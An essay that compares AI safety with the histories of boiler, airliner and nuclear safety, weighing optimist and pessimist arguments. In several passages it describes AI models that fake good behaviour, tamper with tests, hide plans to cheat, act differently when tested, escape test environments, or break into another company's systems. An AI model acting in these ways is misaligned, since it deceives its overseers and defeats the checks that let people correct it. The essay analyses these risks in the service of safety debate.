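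No single discovery made boilers safe. Most of the early progress on the rivers came from craftsmen who machined parts more exactly and found better ways to keep boilers clean and full of water. Scientists did not properly understand how boilers generate steam until well after 1850, by which time river travel was already far less dangerous than in 1830. But even after the rate had fallen by four-fifths, hundreds of people still died every few years. Reaching a toll as low as Britain's 14 deaths took better science, better materials, and inspectors with the power to condemn a boiler.

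### What optimists and pessimists take from boilers

For optimists, this is a record of ordinary engineering succeeding under bad conditions. The theories were wrong, many of the operators were incompetent and Congress was unwilling to act, yet the explosion rate fell almost from the start, without anyone first solving the physics of steam. By the 1850s, boiler explosions killed steamboat travellers at a rate per mile roughly comparable to that of car accidents in the later 20th century. If AI safety is a problem of this kind, people can begin with partial understanding and improve as they go.

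Pessimists point out that boilers became safer slowly and after many deaths. More than a century passed between the Greenwich explosion and the boiler code, and about 3,000 people died on the western rivers alone between 1825 and 1860. Each explosion left other boilers intact, and engineers could learn from it only because they survived to study the wreck.

Leveson herself compared boilers to software that controls dangerous machines, and the comparison supports parts of both views. One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose designers replaced the usual hardware safety locks with software. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave several patients massive overdoses, some fatal, and the manufacturer eventually added hardware locks. Like the boiler engineers, its designers trusted a safety feature without good evidence that it would work.

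Watt had campaigned against high-pressure steam, and Thomas Edison later campaigned against high-voltage electricity, both with little success. The engineer Elihu Thomson also considered high voltage dangerous, but he designed safety devices for it and argued that they would help a company sell. Leveson thought the most practical course was to keep using computers and take Thomson's approach to software. Optimists recommend something similar for AI. But Leveson also called trial and error a very slow way to learn, and warned that with some modern systems "even a few accidents may be disastrous".

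The boiler test of 1852 has no close equivalent in AI. A boiler that holds at one and a half times its working pressure during inspection will hold on the river, at least until it corrodes, but a model that can recognise a test may behave well in it and badly afterwards. AI developers can still stage failures in safe conditions, as Bache did in his quarry, though they have more reason to doubt that the results apply outside those conditions.

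### Cugnot's missing brakes

Some optimists, including Hubinger, think that if alignment is only about as hard as the steam engine, developers will manage it. Dickens disputes this in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*. By 1765 engineers had been working on steam pumps for more than 60 years. Dickens asks the reader to imagine having to build the first steam vehicle that year, and dying if anything is wrong with it. Experience with pumps would not have taught a builder to add brakes, and Cugnot left them off his vehicle even after four years' work.

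In Dickens's version for AI, a company builds a model that is almost powerful enough to be catastrophic. It discovers that the model is faking good behaviour, works out why, and corrects it. The company then uses the same methods on a superintelligence. They fail for a reason that a few small changes would fix, but the new system is clever enough to pass the tests that caught its predecessor. Because it escapes its test environment before anyone makes those changes, a mistake that would otherwise be simple to fix is fatal.

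Several readers replied that this misreads the scale. If the scale measures only total effort, Dickens and the optimists needn't disagree, because a builder with only one attempt may still forget something that takes little effort to invent. A low position on the scale would then not be enough to tell whether people survive. If the scale also counts the lack of a second attempt, Dickens's scenario is not a "steam engine" world.

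Another reader replied that developers will train many models slightly weaker than a superintelligence before they train one, so the change will be more gradual than the change from a pump to a vehicle. The reader accepted that a new catastrophic fault could appear at any step, but saw no reason to think it likely when the last few steps had gone well.

The history of boilers partly supports Dickens here. Engineers could raise steam pressure by small amounts too, and the higher pressures exposed weaknesses in designs and materials that had been adequate at Watt's lower pressures. Gradual change can therefore expose faults that earlier experience did not reveal. But boilers failed in plain view, one at a time, over decades, so their history does not show that new faults will be hidden or that the first will be beyond repair. Dickens gives what he calls an off-the-cuff estimate of a 10% chance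 of extinction from misaligned AI, even if alignment is easy and methods for weaker models carry over to superintelligence. The history of steam can't confirm or refute that estimate, because no boiler explosion could have killed everyone who might have fixed the fault.

### Whether AI will spread slowly enough

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor think AI will leave time for corrections. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products, and argue that each has its own speed limit.

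One of those limits is safety. Two of their examples, reported in Prospect, are hospital systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis, which have often failed in real use, and self-driving cars, which have taken far longer than expected because drivers meet so many unusual situations. People don't hand over important decisions to systems that fail like this, so adoption slows until the systems improve. The follow-up essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives institutions many opportunities to step in. It also argues that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

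Steam fits only the first half of this argument, because it spread slowly but safety still did not keep up. About a century separates Thomas Newcomen's first practical engine from the high-pressure engines of Evans and Trevithick, and the factories and railways took decades more. Yet boat owners bought high-pressure engines long before anyone could explain the explosions, and most of the growth in traffic came between the Philadelphia committee's advice and the law of 1852. Fear of explosions slowed adoption in England, where Watt had publicised the danger. It had little effect on the Mississippi, because owners profited from the engines and passengers had no way to inspect a boiler.

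AI has an advantage that steam lacked, because medicine and road transport, the two fields in Prospect's examples, already have regulators who can keep an unsafe product out of use. Invention & Technology traces such agencies back to the steamboat laws. In fields without a regulator, an AI company's customers, much like the boat owners, can buy a product before learning whether it is safe.

Many organisations have done so. *AI's Next Infrastructure Question* (International Business Times, 2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the share of organisations using AI reached 88% in 2025, about three years after ChatGPT's release. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this figure counts organisations and does not measure how much of their work they have entrusted to AI. A firm that drafts emails with a chatbot has adopted AI without depending on it, whereas a steamboat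 cannot move without its boiler. Reorganising a hospital or a factory around AI could still take decades. But the figure does show that uncertainty about safety has not kept most organisations from using AI.

Their recent work relies less on slow progress in AI itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They regard alignment as one of several defences and want much more attention to resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) considers the framework correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems beginning to improve themselves.

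That exception matters because Dickens's imagined system escapes while its developer is still testing it, so slow adoption by customers would offer no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a system could escape this way, because they think many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, where better design can't remove them. The history of boilers can't settle this disagreement, because an unsold engine could kill people in the workshop but couldn't leave it by itself.

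## Airliners: safety learned from crashes

Optimists about AI often point to airliners. Boilers took more than a century to become safe, but jet airliners went from frequent crashes to very rare ones in about fifty years, while carrying far more people. Engineers achieved much of this by studying wrecks, without waiting for a complete theory of how aircraft fail.

### LeCun's turbojet argument

Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. In a 2023 interview with TIME, he answered Yudkowsky's claim that a slightly flawed superintelligence would escape human control. LeCun compared that scenario to a plan in 1960 to build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests, put a thousand people on board and hope it didn't blow up. He said nobody would be so stupid, and he expects AI developers to be no more reckless.

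LeCun argued that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but making a reliable one takes decades of fine-tuning by people who know thermodynamics and mechanical engineering. In his view, critics of AI are listing possible failures, and nobody can yet describe the remedies in detail because nobody has a good design for a superintelligence. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him comparing worry about superhuman alignment today to worry about turbojet safety in 1920. When OpenAI set out in 2023 to solve alignment within four years, he replied that nobody just "solves" the safety of turbojets, cars or rockets either, and that reliability comes from continuous refinement.

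TIME's editors added a note to the interview pointing out that aviation's trial and error killed thousands of passengers. This understates the toll, since more than 2,000 people died in airliner crashes in 1972 alone.

LeCun is surely right that nobody could have made turbojets safe in 1920, but some safety research can evidently begin before the machine exists. In February 1920 A. A. Griffith, an engineer at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, presented a theory of why small cracks in glass suddenly spread. Later engineers extended it to metals, and it now underlies the rules for how often airlines must inspect their aircraft for cracks. However, Griffith's theory did not prevent the first jet airliners from breaking up.

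LeCun does have a rough plan for AI. He would build in objectives that a system cannot violate, whatever its task, and he thinks choosing them would be somewhat like writing laws for people. Language models have no such built-in objectives, and developers now use fine-tuning to make them behave. In a Paris talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he asked instead for systems that are "controllable and safe by design". Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) reports that he called language models a "dead end" on the way to human-level AI. The safety he promises therefore depends on a kind of system that nobody has finished, while companies sell language models. If language models do lead to superintelligence, his best argument for safety will not apply to it.

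### Predictions about powered flight

The comparison with 1920 also assumes that superintelligence is a long way off. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every field, but he thinks this needs several conceptual breakthroughs first. Experts on flight made similar judgements, and some were badly wrong.

In 1896 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any kind of flight except ballooning. The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine would give its wings four times the area but make it eight times as heavy. He concluded that a machine large enough to carry a person would need some new metal or new force. His geometry was correct, but existing materials and engines were already good enough. On 9 October 1903, two days after Samuel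 Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac, the New York Times suggested that a working one might take between one and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew ten weeks later. Wilbur Wright himself later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years.

Optimists can fairly use this history against anyone who calls alignment hopeless. But people remember these predictions because they were so wrong, and tend to forget the sceptics who were right. Sceptics were right about the nuclear-powered bomber, which the United States abandoned in 1961 after spending about 15 years and a billion dollars on it.

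Kelvin and Newcomb were also mistaken about whether people could fly, which is a different question from whether they could fly safely. In 1908 Thomas Selfridge, flying as Orville Wright's passenger, became the first person to die in an aeroplane crash. If AI follows the same course, powerful systems will arrive sooner than many experts expect and most of the safety work will come afterwards, which is what pessimists fear.

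### Pinker's argument from engineering practice

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker reaches a conclusion close to LeCun's from how engineers normally work. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he treats AI as a technology like any other, which people develop in small steps, design to meet several requirements at once, and test before using. He borrows Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, but just call it building bridges. Russell himself worries about AI far more than Pinker does.

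In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker calls the usual AI disaster stories self-refuting. In one, people tell an AI to maintain the water level behind a dam, and it floods a town. Pinker objects that such stories assume people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine that is a genius but makes elementary mistakes about what people want. He argues that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to install it. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he adds that no complex technology serves only one goal, and that even his Cuisinart, a food processor, has a safety guard.

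Language models have partly confirmed his view of misunderstanding, since they usually interpret requests correctly, including what is left unsaid. But reward hacking doesn't require misunderstanding, because a model that tampers with its tests may have correctly interpreted what its developers wanted. The food processor's guard also works because its designer knew where people would put their fingers. Developers would need comparable knowledge of how an AI might fail.

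The dispute resumed in September 2026, when the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* but maintained that most scenarios of AI doom are preposterous. He argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that he needs only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He argued that if each generation improves on the last, AI will at some point surpass people, and he complained that Pinker had repeatedly doubted such improvement.

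Alexander's reply matters for Pinker's safety guard because a guard designed for a kitchen appliance doesn't have to withstand something cleverer than its designer. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) recounts one ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander and others published in 2025. In that ending, a superintelligence waits until "it looks like alignment was solved", and cures most diseases and ends poverty before it exterminates humanity. The story is invented, so it isn't evidence that this will happen. But the disaster in it doesn't depend on anyone foolishly skipping the tests, since an AI that was biding its time would pass them.

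### The Comet

The first jet airliner, de Havilland's Comet, also passed its tests. It entered service with the British airline BOAC in May 1952 and flew far higher than its piston-engined rivals, so its cabin had to hold much more pressure against the thin air outside. Each flight stretched and relaxed the metal skin. This can cause fatigue, in which repeated loads break metal that would easily survive any one of them. Railway engineers had studied fatigue since the 1840s, after axles snapped without warning.

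On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC grounded its fleet. Investigators could not establish the cause while most of the wreck was still on the seabed, but they thought fire was the most likely. Engineers made dozens of changes, none of which fixed the actual fault, and the Comets returned to service on 23 March. Sixteen days later another broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

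Britain then withdrew the Comet's certificate, and Arnold Hall's team at Farnborough took over the investigation. The team put a complete Comet in a water tank, with its wings sticking out, and repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin and out again to simulate flights. It used water for the same reason as the steamboat inspectors of 1852, because a cabin full of air would have exploded. The aircraft had already made 1,221 pressurised flights. After 1,836 more simulated flights, the cabin tore open from the corner of an opening in its side. The Royal Navy had meanwhile recovered much of the Elba wreck, which also had a fatigue crack at the edge of an opening, this time in the roof.

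De Havilland had tested a section of cabin for fatigue, putting it through some 18,000 cycles of pressure without a failure, yet the two lost aircraft had made only about 1,290 and 900 flights. The engineers had earlier pumped the same section up to as much as twice its normal pressure to check its strength. This stretched the metal slightly where the stress was highest, and when the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed those points and made them resist cracking, so the section lasted longer in the fatigue test than it otherwise would have. The company had also underestimated the stress at the corners of the openings, because its calculations averaged the stress over a wider area.

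The findings quickly spread through the industry. De Havilland gave the new Comet a thicker skin and redesigned openings, and manufacturers learned to run fatigue tests on airframes that had not already been through a strength test. The Comet 4 began the first transatlantic jet service in October 1958, but Boeing's 707 followed within weeks and took most of the market.

Fatigue continued to cause crashes. In 1977, 23 years after the Elba crash, a Boeing 707 freighter lost part of its tail near Lusaka, Zambia, although its designers had meant the structure to survive a crack. American regulators then revised the remedy, requiring manufacturers to assume that cracks will occur and to schedule inspections that find them in time.

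*Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* discusses an exchange in which LeCun dismissed the idea of an AI takeover by writing that "we will obviously design them to not do so". De Havilland also intended the Comet not to burst, and tested it extensively, but Comets still burst in flight.

### How flying became safe

Jets still became much safer within a few years. The insurer Allianz estimates that American and Canadian operators had 40 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than two per million within ten years. The 1959 figure is based on only a handful of crashes because so few jets were flying, but the later decline is well established. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra calculated the risk of death for air passengers worldwide.

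| Years | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk per boarding fell by a factor of about 39, and it kept falling after the easy improvements had been made. Crashes are now so rare that one year's count is a poor measure of safety. The airlines' trade association, IATA, counted one fatal accident in 2023 and seven in 2024, when airlines made about 40 million flights. In June 2025, the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad killed 260 people.

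Jet engines broke down less often than piston engines, but better machinery was only part of why flying became safer. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. American regulators responded by requiring an instrument that sounds an alarm when a plane gets too close to the ground. In 1976, NASA began collecting confidential reports of mistakes and near misses, and pilots who promptly reported an honest error could usually avoid a penalty.

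The deadliest airliner accident involved two aircraft in working order. In March 1977 a KLM captain at Tenerife began his take-off without clearance and hit another Boeing 747 in the fog, killing 583 people. His flight engineer had asked whether the runway was clear, but the captain dismissed the question. Airlines afterwards began training junior crew to challenge captains and training captains to listen to them.

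The refinement LeCun describes did happen, but much of it consisted of changing what people were allowed to say and whom they had to tell. AI companies can adopt these practices without solving any technical problem, but even companies with good engineers can neglect them.

### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing crashes show how far safety can slip in a mature industry. To compete with a new Airbus, Boeing fitted larger engines to its 737, a 1960s design, and moved them forward. This changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018 a faulty reading set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the pilots, whose manuals did not mention MCAS, lost control. On 10 March 2019 a faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines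 flight, and those pilots lost control too. The crashes killed 346 people.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, use the MAX as an example of how bad incentives undermine safety. Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed many safety activities and argued to regulators that the software's success on a military tanker, the KC-46, was enough evidence of its safety. But the tanker's version, unlike the deadly one on the MAX, compared two sensors and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the controls. Kroll and colleagues think AI developers make a similar mistake when they treat a model's test scores as proof that a product built around it will be safe.

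The delay in acting after the first 737 MAX crash is harder to excuse than the plane's original design. After that crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more over the life of the fleet, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash killed 157 people before anyone acted fully on what the first had shown. US airlines could not fly the MAX again until late 2020.

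Kroll and colleagues agree with LeCun that nobody solves safety for good, but draw the less comfortable conclusion that an organisation has to keep working at it and will let it decay if managers reward speed. They also reject pessimists' talk of AI as a disaster in itself, because it distracts from how particular systems fail in use.

### Wreckage, investigators and customers

Aviation's safety record depended on good engineers, but also on investigators who could examine each wreck and publish what they found, and on an industry that survived the crashes and had reason to change. AI developers have some of these advantages.

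AI developers can gather evidence more easily than Hall's team, which needed months to recover pieces of a Comet from the sea. They can log everything an AI agent did and run identical copies of the model thousands of times to see whether it does the same thing again. Finding the cause is harder, because researchers often cannot tell which of a model's billions of numbers produced a particular action, whereas a fatigue crack has a definite place in the metal. Re-runs can also mislead because a model may act differently when it detects that it is being tested, a problem Farnborough's engineers did not face with aluminium.

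In most countries, a public body independent of the manufacturer and the airline investigates crashes. AI companies still do much of the investigation of their own incidents and have considerable say over what the public learns. Nothing about the technology requires this arrangement, and governments could change it, as aviation also began without independent investigators.

Punishment by customers and regulators is weaker still. An airliner crash kills the airline's own passengers and crew, so airlines have a strong reason to avoid a dangerous model. Harm from AI more often falls on outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, held OpenAI's management responsible. If AI companies had to pay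 for such damage, they would have the same motive to prevent it that boiler insurers had.

LeCun told Forlini that the recent incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain the agents. He may well be right, and ordinary engineering could fix the fault he describes. But MCAS also did what it was designed to do, and the MAX crashes were preventable too. Companies building the most capable AI systems are failing at precautions they already know how to take, which is not very reassuring.

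Each AI incident so far has left people free to correct the mistake, as the Comet crashes did. Pessimists doubt that this will be true of the first critical try. LeCun answers that there will be no such sudden moment. The Korean news article *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports him saying in Seoul that AI improves gradually across many fields, and that with proper safety standards, developing it is safer than building jets. Gradual progress would certainly help, but a gradual change can still go unnoticed, as the weakening of the Comet's cabin did until it burst.

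*Wizards and prophets of AI* points out that a rogue AI would be an intelligent adversary, able to make its own plans, whereas aircraft designers contend only with nature. LeCun's example of putting a thousand passengers on an untested jet is absurd because a test pilot could fly it first, risking only the crew and perhaps a few people on the ground. If an AI system could escape during its tests, as Dickens imagines, developers would have no equally safe way to try it out.

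## Nuclear energy: calculated risks and accidents

On 2 December 1942, physicists started the first nuclear reactor in a squash court under the stands of a stadium in the middle of Chicago. It worked safely on its first run because they had already measured or calculated nearly everything that mattered. This is a strong precedent for optimists about AI safety. Pessimists also have strong precedents, including a 1954 bomb that was two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected and the Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in 1986 seconds after its operators pressed the shutdown button.

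### The first reactor

When a uranium-235 atom absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, releasing energy and an average of about 2.4 new neutrons. Some of these escape, and others are absorbed by atoms that don't split. Physicists use the letter k for the average number of further splits each split causes. If k is 0.9, a thousand splits lead to 900, then 810, and the reaction dies out. At exactly 1 it holds steady, and the reactor is "critical". Above 1 it grows, and how fast depends on how long each round of splits takes.

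Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who led the work, could measure k without building anything dangerous. In a small stack of graphite and uranium, most neutrons leak out and the reaction can't sustain itself, but Fermi could use the way they thinned out across the stack to calculate k for a larger one. The first such stack, at Columbia University in 1941, indicated that k would be only 0.87 however large the pile. Fermi's group found purer materials, and by July 1942, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), its measurements were good enough to settle the design of a full-size pile. The team took more readings as that pile grew, and Fermi correctly calculated that it would become critical at the 57th layer.

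Physicists also knew why they would have time to react. Most of the new neutrons appear at once, and in a graphite pile each lasts about a thousandth of a second. Fermi reported that k reached 1.0006 that afternoon. If all the neutrons had been of this prompt kind, the pile's power would have doubled about every second. But roughly 0.65% of them come from the fragments of split atoms, which release them about 13 seconds later on average. These delayed neutrons raise the average time between rounds to

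0.0065 × 13 seconds + 0.001 seconds ≈ 0.086 seconds,

which is nearly a hundred times longer. The power doubled only about every two minutes, slowly enough for a person to push in a rod. This holds as long as k stays below about 1.0065. Above that, the prompt neutrons can keep the reaction growing without waiting for the delayed ones. Researchers in Washington had discovered delayed neutrons in 1939, less than four years before Fermi's team depended on them.

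On the day, George Weil drew out the last control rod a little at a time. At each stop Fermi predicted the next reading. OSTI recounts that he was still checking figures on his slide rule just before the pile became self-sustaining. Another rod hung from a rope, and Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut the rope. Argonne National Laboratory quotes him recalling that he "felt silly as hell" because everyone knew the science would be right. According to Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential*, Fermi ordered the reactor shut down after 28 minutes. Its power had reached about half a watt.

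AI developers also experiment on small systems and extrapolate to large ones, and they can forecast fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict the next word. But they have no measurement of how close a model is to being dangerous, whereas Fermi could use k to tell whether the pile's reaction would die out or grow. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky uses the Chicago pile to argue that an AI's self-improvement has a similar threshold. The process dies out if each improvement leads on average to slightly less than one further improvement, and accelerates if it leads to slightly more than one.

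Even in wartime nuclear physics, theory sometimes lagged behind practice. In September 1944 the first full-scale reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, started up normally and then lost power within hours. The reaction was producing xenon-135, a gas that strongly absorbs neutrons, and nobody had allowed for it. Engineers from the chemical company DuPont had insisted on room for 2,004 fuel tubes instead of the 1,500 in the physicists' design, and filling the spare tubes overcame the xenon. DuPont had not foreseen the problem either, but it had left a margin for unexpected problems.

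### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, under the code name Castle Bravo. Its designers expected it to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT, but the force was 15 million.

The designers misjudged the bomb's fuel, which contained two kinds of lithium. About 40% was lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it, and tritium feeds the explosion. The rest was lithium-7, which they treated as nearly inert. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 into tritium, helium and another neutron, and the bomb produced many fast neutrons. Most of the lithium they had discounted therefore also acted as fuel. The first American hydrogen bomb, tested in 1952, had not revealed the error because its fuel was liquid deuterium.

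Fallout reached inhabited islands, and the Americans took two days to evacuate Rongelap. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose 23 crew members all developed radiation sickness. The radio operator died that September.

These designers included some of the best physicists in the world, had ample money, and worked from a theory that was correct about almost everything, but missing one reaction was enough to make their prediction wrong. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord contrasts Bravo with an earlier calculation, which correctly found that an atomic bomb could not set the atmosphere alight. He considers one correct result out of two too poor a record to stake humanity's future on. This is a little hard on the atmospheric calculation, because it used deliberately pessimistic assumptions and the Bravo calculation did not. But his comparison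 does show that the harm a mistake causes depends heavily on which calculation contains it.

### How Chernobyl exploded

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was an RBMK, which used graphite to slow its neutrons, as Fermi's pile had, and water to carry away the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons. When it boiled, the steam that replaced it absorbed fewer, so the power rose and boiled more water. In most Western power reactors, the water itself slows the neutrons, so boiling weakens the reaction. Other effects kept an RBMK stable at high power, but they were too weak to do so at low power.

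Staff had planned a safety test for 25 April 1986 to find out whether a turbine still spinning after a power cut could run the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. The grid controller in Kyiv needed the electricity and delayed the test by about nine hours, so it fell to the night shift, which had prepared less for it.

Soon after midnight the power dropped almost to nothing. Xenon, the same gas that had stopped the Hanford reactor, built up and kept the power low. To raise it, the operators pulled out nearly all of the 211 control rods, leaving the equivalent of about eight in the core when their rules required at least 15. They reached only 200 megawatts, about 6% of full power and well below the 700 planned for the test.

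The test began at 1:23:04 a.m. As the turbine slowed, the pumps slowed too, and more water turned to steam. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency button, which sends all the rods into the core.

A control rod took about 18 seconds to insert fully. A length of graphite hung below its neutron-absorbing section to keep water out of the channel while the rod was raised. When a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, so the shutdown strengthened the reaction there for the first few seconds. Power surged, and in the standard reconstruction, k passed the point at which the reaction can grow without delayed neutrons. Explosions destroyed the reactor within about ten seconds, when the rods were less than halfway in.

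The operators did not know that the button could do this. Soviet engineers did, because they had seen the effect in 1983 while starting up two reactors, including this unit at Chernobyl. The designers wrote to the plants and proposed changes, but nobody made the changes. The operating rules omitted the fact that the shutdown system itself became dangerous with too few rods in the core. In 1986 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put most of the blame on the operators. It revised its report in 1992 and put far more of the blame on the design.

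Two workers died that night, and 28 more died of radiation sickness within months. In 2005 a group of UN agencies and governments estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die of radiation-induced cancer. Other published estimates are much higher.

An optimist can fairly call the fault ordinary. Engineers understood it three years before the accident, and afterwards they kept more rods in the core, changed the fuel and made the shutdown faster. Other RBMKs ran for decades more. But the engineers' knowledge was not enough to prevent the accident, because it never reached the operators. AI developers have already seen a milder case of a safety measure backfiring, as the shutdown button did. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped writing down the plans.

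### Predicted and observed accident rates

Nuclear engineers calculate the odds of a meltdown so that they don't have to learn them from actual meltdowns. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which Norman Rasmussen of MIT led for the US government, was the first large attempt to do this. His team listed the ways a reactor core might overheat, estimated how often each pump, valve and operator would fail, and multiplied the probabilities along each chain of events.

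Suppose a pump and its backup each fail to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if something like a flood also disables both once in 1,000 attempts, joint failures are about eleven times as common, so an analyst who didn't think of the flood could greatly underestimate the risk.

Rasmussen's team estimated about one core meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, and that March a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.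 The study deserves some credit for rating small leaks and operator errors as a bigger danger than the large pipe breaks that designers worried about.

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so by Rasmussen's figure there should have been about one meltdown. There have been five: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and three reactors at Fukushima in Japan, where a tsunami knocked out the backup power in 2011. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, or five times the prediction, though other ways of counting give different answers.

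| What to count | Number | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Number predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors whose cores melted or exploded | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 |
| The same, counting Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 |
| The five, plus three earlier partial meltdowns | 8 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 |
| Three Mile Island alone, in the United States | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.25 |

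The earlier partial meltdowns in the third row happened in 1966 at Fermi 1, an experimental plant near Detroit, and in 1969 and 1980 at Saint-Laurent in France. Defenders of the estimate would leave them out, and could leave out Chernobyl too, because Rasmussen's team studied two ordinary American water-cooled reactors.

It matters a good deal whether Fukushima counts as one meltdown or three. If meltdowns strike at random and the expected number is one, the chance of five or more is about 0.4%, which would be strong evidence against the estimate. The chance of three or more is about 8%. For the United States alone, the study predicted a quarter of a meltdown, so the chance of at least one was about 22%, and the single meltdown that occurred is unremarkable. Counting Fukushima once is right for this test because its three meltdowns were not independent. But doing so leaves out the most useful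 lesson of Fukushima, which is that one wave disabled several safeguards whose failure probabilities a careless analyst would have multiplied together.

Two of the three accidents happened in the first 4,000 or so reactor-years and only one in the 16,000 since. This suggests that the industry has learned from its mistakes, but a constant accident rate would still produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in ten. Designers of newer reactors often calculate accident risks below one in a million per reactor per year. At that rate, the world's roughly 440 reactors would average less than one accident every 2,000 years, so experience can't confirm the figure.

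An error of a factor of five is reasonable for a calculation made with little experience to draw on. Even counting Chernobyl, nuclear plants have killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal has. A similar calculation for a superintelligence would have no failure rates to multiply, and the safeguards would not fail independently if the system were trying to get past them.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison

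Yudkowsky and Soares use Chernobyl as a warning in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They stress that a reactor's chain reaction feeds on itself, can run faster than people can respond, and leaves little room between useful and explosive. They expect the same of superintelligence. *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, a page on the book's website, extends the comparison and includes some points in AI's favour.

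Yudkowsky and Soares grant that aligning an AI might be easier than engineering a nuclear plant in two respects. First, AI systems could help with the work, although both writers doubt that this will matter much. Second, people who fully understood what they were building could choose how an AI thinks, whereas nobody can choose the physics of uranium. Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody is close to understanding AI that well. The second advantage may also be smaller than it seems, because reactor designers have choices too. The physics was the same in every country, but the RBMK responded dangerously to boiling because of how its designers had arranged the graphite and water.

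Yudkowsky and Soares list ten ways in which AI is a harder problem than nuclear weapons. Unlike a bomb, a superintelligence would be smarter than humanity, could copy and improve itself, and would make its own plans, possibly including one to stop belonging to its makers. The science of bombs is well understood. Bombs are hard to make, while a laboratory that has trained one AI model can be running 100,000 copies a week later. Most realistic nuclear wars would leave survivors who could rebuild. Investors are not paying to multiply nuclear stockpiles tenfold every year, physicists agree that nuclear weapons kill, and world leaders work hard to avoid a nuclear war that could kill their own families.

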